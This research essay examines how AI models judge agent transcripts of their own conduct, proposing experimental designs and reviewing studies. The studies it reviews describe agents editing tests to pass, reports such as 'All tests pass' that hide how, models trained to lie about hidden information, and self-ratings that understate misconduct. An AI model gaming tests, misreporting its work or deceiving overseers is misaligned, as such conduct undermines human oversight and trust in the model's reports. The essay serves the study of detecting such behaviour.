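Pasting an anonymous log into a user's message corresponds to the second row of St. Amand's table, where even the best model recognized its own work only 61.5% of the time. But a long log contains many more clues to its author than a short answer does. The agent may habitually search a project before opening any file, prefer certain commands or report its progress in a characteristic way. Tool names may also reveal which company's product the agent ran in.

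None of these studies tested whether a model recognizes an unlabeled agent transcript as its own and judges it more leniently for that reason. St. Amand and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to much longer texts or to records of a model's reasoning. The five earlier studies they compare all used final answers. The closest evidence comes from experiments described earlier. Khullar's team found little leniency toward a model's own patches in fresh conversations, but a patch shows only the result of the work. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues asked models whether coding runs were their own, and some models claimed their successful runs more readily than their failed ones.

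That last result suggests that recognition might matter less for misconduct than for good work. A model that reads about an agent overwriting expected test results may assume that another model did it, and so have no reason to be lenient. But if the agent edited the tests because it considered this a fair reading of the request, a judge that is the same model may agree when it reads the log, whether or not it recognizes the author.

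Disguising a log is also harder than disguising an essay. An evaluator can paraphrase the agent's remarks, but the commands and their order are the evidence, so changing them could misrepresent what the agent did. To test whether the remaining clues matter, an experimenter could have two models carry out the same task with the same misconduct. Each model would then judge both logs, once with the remarks intact and once after a third model has paraphrased them. If each model is more lenient toward its own log than the other judge is, and paraphrasing shrinks the difference, the wording is part of the cause. Any remaining leniency could come from recognizable tool habits or from the judge sharing the agent's judgment, and this experiment couldn't distinguish the two.

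## Using a re-presented transcript to ask whether a model did wrong

Suppose the programmer asks "Why did you cheat?" and the test-editing agent admits to cheating. An evaluator then pastes the log into a fresh conversation without naming the author and asks whether the agent's conduct was acceptable. The model condemns the edits again. The two verdicts could match even if the accusation and the apparent authorship both strongly affected the first answer, because an accusation pushes a model toward admitting fault while apparent authorship pushes it toward excusing it, and the two effects can offset each other.

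### How two errors can produce a right answer

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model would rate the tampering 7 out of 10 for seriousness if neither apparent authorship nor an accusation influenced it. If apparent authorship lowers the rating by 3 points and the accusation raises it by 3, the model still answers 7, but only because the two errors happen to cancel. When a polite user asks about the same edits without the accusation, the rating drops to 4.

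The errors are less likely to cancel when the log shows no wrongdoing. Khullar and colleagues found that apparent authorship mainly raised the ratings of bad patches, so in this case there may be little leniency to offset the effect of the accusation.

Moving the log to a fresh conversation and asking a neutral question removes both influences. If the verdict becomes harsher, leniency probably outweighed the accusation in the original conversation, but the accusation may still have had an effect. The reverse applies if the verdict becomes milder. The move may also have dropped context that justified the first answer, such as an earlier message in which the programmer allowed the edits.

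### A design that separates the two errors

To tell the influences apart, an experimenter has to vary them independently. Half the transcripts should record misconduct and half should be clean. Each should appear in the model's own turn, in a user message that names no author, and in a user message that names another AI as the author. Each version should be paired once with a neutral question and once with a question that presupposes fault. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions.

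The guilty and clean transcripts should look alike, as in the running example, where only the programmer's request differs. A model that simply associates edited tests with cheating will then judge both guilty.

The questions also need comparable scoring. "Why did you cheat?" isn't a yes-or-no question, so the experimenter would have to count the replies that accept the accusation. Or the experimenter could end every prompt with the same yes-or-no question, such as "Did this break the programmer's instructions?", and put the accusing question before it in half the conditions.

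The figures in the next table are invented. They show how often a model judges the conduct to be wrong in three of the twelve conditions. A hit is a verdict of wrongdoing on a guilty transcript, and a false alarm is the same verdict on a clean one.

| Presentation | Question | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own turn | Neutral | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Own turn | Accusing | 90% | 45% | 45 points |
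| User's message, no author | Neutral | 85% | 10% | 75 points |

The accusing question is the worst of the three when clean transcripts are included, though it would look best in a test of only guilty ones, where it catches 90% of the misconduct. It raised the rate of "wrong" verdicts by 30 points on guilty transcripts and by 40 on clean ones, so the model admitted fault more often without getting better at detecting it. Moving the transcript out of the model's turn raised the rate by 25 points on guilty transcripts and by 5 on clean ones, so most of the additional "wrong" verdicts were correct.

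The table also shows how an accusing question can offset a model's leniency in its own turn. On guilty transcripts, the results for that question and for the neutral question about the pasted log differ by only 5 points, so reframing appears to have little effect. The leniency is visible only when the neutral question is asked in the model's own turn.

These three conditions do not include an accusation against an unnamed agent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this condition produced 92% hits and 25% false alarms. The accusation would then add 15 points of false alarms when the model judges a pasted log, compared with the 40 it adds when the model judges its own turn. The other 25 points would depend on the model being the one accused.

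Labeling the transcript as another AI's work checks whether the wording affects the verdict. Most judges mark work down when it is labeled as another model's, so harsher verdicts with that label than on the unnamed log would reflect the label rather than the model's leniency toward itself.

Hits minus false alarms gives both errors equal weight, which may not suit an operator who reviews many logs. If 50 of 1,000 logs record misconduct, the neutral question about pasted logs flags about 43 of those 50 and 95 clean logs, so 31% of the flagged logs record misconduct. In the model's own turn, the neutral question flags 30 of the 50 and about 48 clean logs, which raises that share to 39%. The accusing question flags 45 of the 50 and about 428 clean logs. An operator with little time to investigate false alarms might prefer the neutral question in the model's own turn, even though it misses 20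 of the 50 cases.

With 100 guilty and 100 clean transcripts per condition, and assuming independent answers, the 20-point gap between the two neutral conditions is about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The 10-point gap between the two questions in the model's own turn is only about 1.3.

Ideally, the judging model should have produced the transcripts itself, because leniency toward code often disappeared when another model had written it. Some recent models cheat often enough to make such transcripts easy to collect. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents 20 short programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An episode counted as cheating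 if the agent edited the test file or made its program pass the contradictory test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its 120 episodes and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, so an experimenter would need other tasks for those models.

The same tasks could also supply clean transcripts. When Ozer and Nti added an instruction that gave the specification priority and asked agents to report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes. But the result suggests that some agents had been unsure which instruction took priority, so it is debatable whether the original episodes were misconduct.

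### Experiments that cover parts of the design

No published experiment seems to have combined an accusation with a third-person presentation for transcripts both with and without wrongdoing. Three recent papers cover parts of this design.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested how agents respond to false accusations about correct work. In each of 365 tasks, an agent either completes some work correctly or takes over correct work from an earlier session, then encounters a claim that the work caused a problem. The agent's files contain the reasons for the work but not the facts that would settle the dispute, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the blame in 3.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41.0% and the small Qwen3.5 9B in 68.7%.

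These figures are false-alarm rates without matching hit rates, so an agent that rejected every accusation would get a perfect score. Mao and colleagues note that their design could also include justified accusations, which would provide the missing hit rates.

Their results also suggest that the effects of accusation and authorship may not be additive. The ten models with the best overall scores accepted more blame for work they had just completed than for inherited work, while the other four accepted less. If authorship explains this, an accused model may sometimes be quicker to admit fault in its own work than in somebody else's, which is the opposite of leniency. But the two kinds of work came from different tasks, and only the inherited work came with saved evidence, so authorship may not be the cause. Testing all the combinations of accusation and authorship would still be safer than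 measuring each effect alone and adding the results.

In *VirtualCrime* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues assigned eight models a criminal role in a text simulation, then gave each model its own action log and asked whether the log showed it producing three listed actions. Some prompts added that a user had carried out the plan in the real world. Others added that responsibility depended on whether the user had directed the plan or the model had initiated it.

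Six models acknowledged the actions in 88% to 100% of runs whatever the prompt said. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged them in 87.5% of runs under the plain prompt, but only 6.2% when the prompt combined the responsibility statement with a claim of complete records of real-world use. Its refusals rose from 4.5% to 73.2%. The responsibility statement alone lowered acknowledgement by 52.7 percentage points. Raising the stakes can therefore make a model refuse to answer, whereas accusations in the other experiments often made models give in.

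Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 91.8% of runs even under the plain prompt. Tang and colleagues found that it refused regardless of whose logs they showed it, which suggests it wasn't protecting itself. An evaluator should therefore count refusals separately from denials and test the model on other models' logs too. Tang and colleagues also asked only what the model had done, so the answers measure acknowledgement of the facts, not moral judgment.

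*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of presentation. It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a test program exit before it checks anything. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. They then questioned the model about reward-hacking outputs, presented once as its own work and once in the third person. The trained model approved of the outputs more than the original model did. But this result compares the two models rather than the two presentations, and every output was a hack, so it can't show whether either presentation helps a model distinguish work that contains a hack from work that doesn't.

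Jose and Stastny also show why a model's later behavior may be hard to predict from its verdicts. They next trained models to hack for reward. Those that had read the approving documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misaligned behavior, such as framing a colleague, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those that had not. Teaching a model to call hacking acceptable changed its verdicts but did not prevent the wider misbehavior that learning to hack can cause.

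### Recognizing a fault and reporting it

The main objection to re-presenting a transcript is that it tests the wrong ability. A model that condemns a pasted log can recognize the fault as a reader, but it may not have recognized it while acting, and it might not have reported it to the user. The log may also lack the private reasoning that would show what the model noticed at the time.

Ozer and Nti's cheating episodes show how far apart recognition and reporting can be. Two model judges read each agent's reasoning, code and final report, and a finding counted only if both made it:

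| Model | Cheating episodes | Reasoning recognized the conflict | Reasoning called the approach a hack or cheating | Report explained the conflict clearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 35% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 42% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 57% | 84% |
| All | 467 | 97% | 34% | 30% |

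Nearly all the agents noticed that a test contradicted the specification, but fewer than a third of the reports explained this clearly. In 34% of episodes, the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning, but its report omitted it or misrepresented the code. Many of these reports contained no false statements. "All tests pass" was true but left out how the agent had made them pass.

An agent can recognize a conflict without recognizing a fault. Only a third of the agents described their own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and some of the others may have considered it a legitimate way to meet a contradictory request. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini returned only summaries of their reasoning, so their recognition figures are minimums. The agents were also writing up their work rather than answering a question about their conduct, so they weren't necessarily denying a fault when they didn't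 mention one.

A model may also condemn misconduct and still engage in it. In an earlier part of the study, Ozer and Nti gave models workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the honest option in all 200 dilemmas, then cheated in most of its programming episodes. The tasks differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but a model that condemns the misconduct in a pasted log could plausibly commit it when given the same task.

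Losing a model's private reasoning can matter most when the model is hiding information. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to act on hidden information or hidden habits and to deny this when asked. One version assumed that the user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form, and its reasoning cited the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, then told the user that it had no information.

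A judge that read the reasoning detected such lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Three methods that used the model's internal activity or token probabilities reached 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. Cooney and colleagues note that this comparison favors the judge, because they kept only models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Still, pasting in only the question and answer would leave out the best evidence that the model had lied.

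The objection is correct about what the verdict proves, but the verdict is useful for the narrower question of whether an agent broke its instructions, which often doesn't depend on what the agent realized. If the programmer never allowed changes to the tests, the edits were a breach even if the agent thought they were helpful. A pasted log can be enough to judge whether such a breach occurred.

The verdict also helps explain why a model did not report a fault in its work. If the model cannot find the fault in a pasted log, it may have failed to report it simply because it lacks the ability to spot it. If it finds the fault easily, inability is less likely to be the reason. The reasoning from the original run can then help distinguish a fault the model overlooked while working from one it noticed and left out of its report.

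However, including that reasoning in the pasted log changes the test. If the reasoning contains the words "this is a hack", the model can condemn the edits by repeating its earlier judgment. An evaluator could ask for one verdict on the actions alone and a second on the actions with the reasoning. The first would test whether the model can recognize the fault, and the second would help establish whether the agent knew about it.

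### Asking for a confession in the same conversation

Another approach is to train models to report their faults in the same conversation. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After the model's main answer, a further message asks for a confession, an account of whether the answer complied with the letter and spirit of its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the main answer's reward, so the model cannot raise that reward by hiding a fault in the confession. When the model lied or left out a shortcoming in its main answer, it often confessed, and training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions.

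Asking the model about its action in the original conversation preserves context that a pasted log might lose, but it also leaves the action in the model's own turn, where Khullar and colleagues measured leniency. Training the model to confess honestly might remove that leniency, or it might teach the model to report some kinds of fault and still excuse others.

Re-presentation could help check this. The experimenter would collect the model's confessions, paste the same episodes into fresh conversations without the confessions, and count the faults the model finds there but did not confess. Episodes without faults would show whether the model had also learned to confess to things it had not done.

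A model that admits a fault may still understate its severity. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models reported their own misbehavior, such as sycophancy or reward hacking, and rated its severity. An outside judge rated 478 of these cases medium or high. The models had rated 474 of them low, and they never rated any case high. The judge could have been too harsh in some cases, but ratings that are almost always low cannot separate minor faults from serious ones. An evaluator who recorded only whether a model admitted a fault would miss this, so evaluators should also ask the model to rate the fault's severity.

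### Self-audits that rank models in the wrong order

If some models judge themselves more strictly than others, their admissions don't show which of them behaves worse. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) compared models' self-audits with an outside judge's audits for a different fault, inventing facts about the user. The researchers gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and set six tasks, such as writing a dating profile or describing the person's home. Each model then listed the claims it had made about the person and classified each as supported, a reasonable inference, a stereotype or a fabrication, with the last two counted as faults.

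The outside judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was not one of the 12 models, though Claude Opus 4.6 was. It agreed with a human annotator about whether a claim was a fault on 95% of 400 claims. The judge found faults in 35% to 49% of each model's claims.

Across the models, the fault rates from self-audits and from the judge had a rank correlation of −0.60, so models that reported fewer faults tended to have more according to the judge. Qwen3-8B reported a rate of 13.0%, while the judge found 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 reported 58.2%, while the judge found 43.1%.

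With only 12 models, the correlation is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and Sun and colleagues call the result exploratory. It also depends heavily on two of the weaker models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, which understated their faults the most. Leaving them out weakens the correlation to about −0.33.

The result also doesn't show that models are generally lenient toward themselves, because about half of them reported more faults than the judge found. Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they apply the labels. The models and the judge also extracted different sets of claims. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 claims per response, while the judge found 12 in the same text.

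The audit prompt quoted the response in a new message and labeled it as the model's own with the words "Your response was". No model audited the same response without that label, or audited another model's response, so the study cannot show whether apparent authorship affected the ratings.

Self-audits were more useful for comparing one model's responses than for comparing models. They separated a model's worse responses from its better ones with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.83, and nine of the 12 models reached about 0.75 or more. An operator could use a model's verdicts to decide which of its logs to check first, but can't conclude from fewer admissions that one model behaves better than another.

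### Reporting what influenced an answer

A model could also help an evaluator by reporting that an accusation had changed its verdict. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied models' ability to report whether users' suggestions had changed their answers to factual questions. They use "self-attribution" to mean stating which supplied information an answer depended on, not favoring one's own work.

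To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, the team asked each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three repeats or had not given it originally. They left out the cases in between.

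Nine of 11 leading models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of suggestions that had made no difference, a gap of only 6 points. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 55% and 23%, a gap of 32 points.

The team's training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses and corrects only the final line, which states what the answer relied on. The model then trains on the corrected responses. Before training, Qwen3-8B left out almost every suggestion that had influenced its answers. Afterward, it acknowledged 86% of them and wrongly credited 14% of the suggestions that had not.

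Zhou and colleagues also trained the same model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning instead. After this training, its reasoning acknowledged them with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answers stayed at 0.50, no better than guessing. As in the cheating episodes, information in the model's reasoning often did not reach the user.

CREDIT's benefits depend on what the training covers. When Qwen3-8B was trained only on users' suggestions, its balanced accuracy for information from tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53. The experiments also used short-answer questions rather than accusations about conduct. A model trained with CREDIT might not detect that "Why did you cheat?" had influenced its verdict, because that question assumes the model cheated instead of suggesting an answer. An evaluator can measure the accusation's influence by removing it, asking again several times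 and checking whether the verdict changes, which is how Zhou's team created the training labels.
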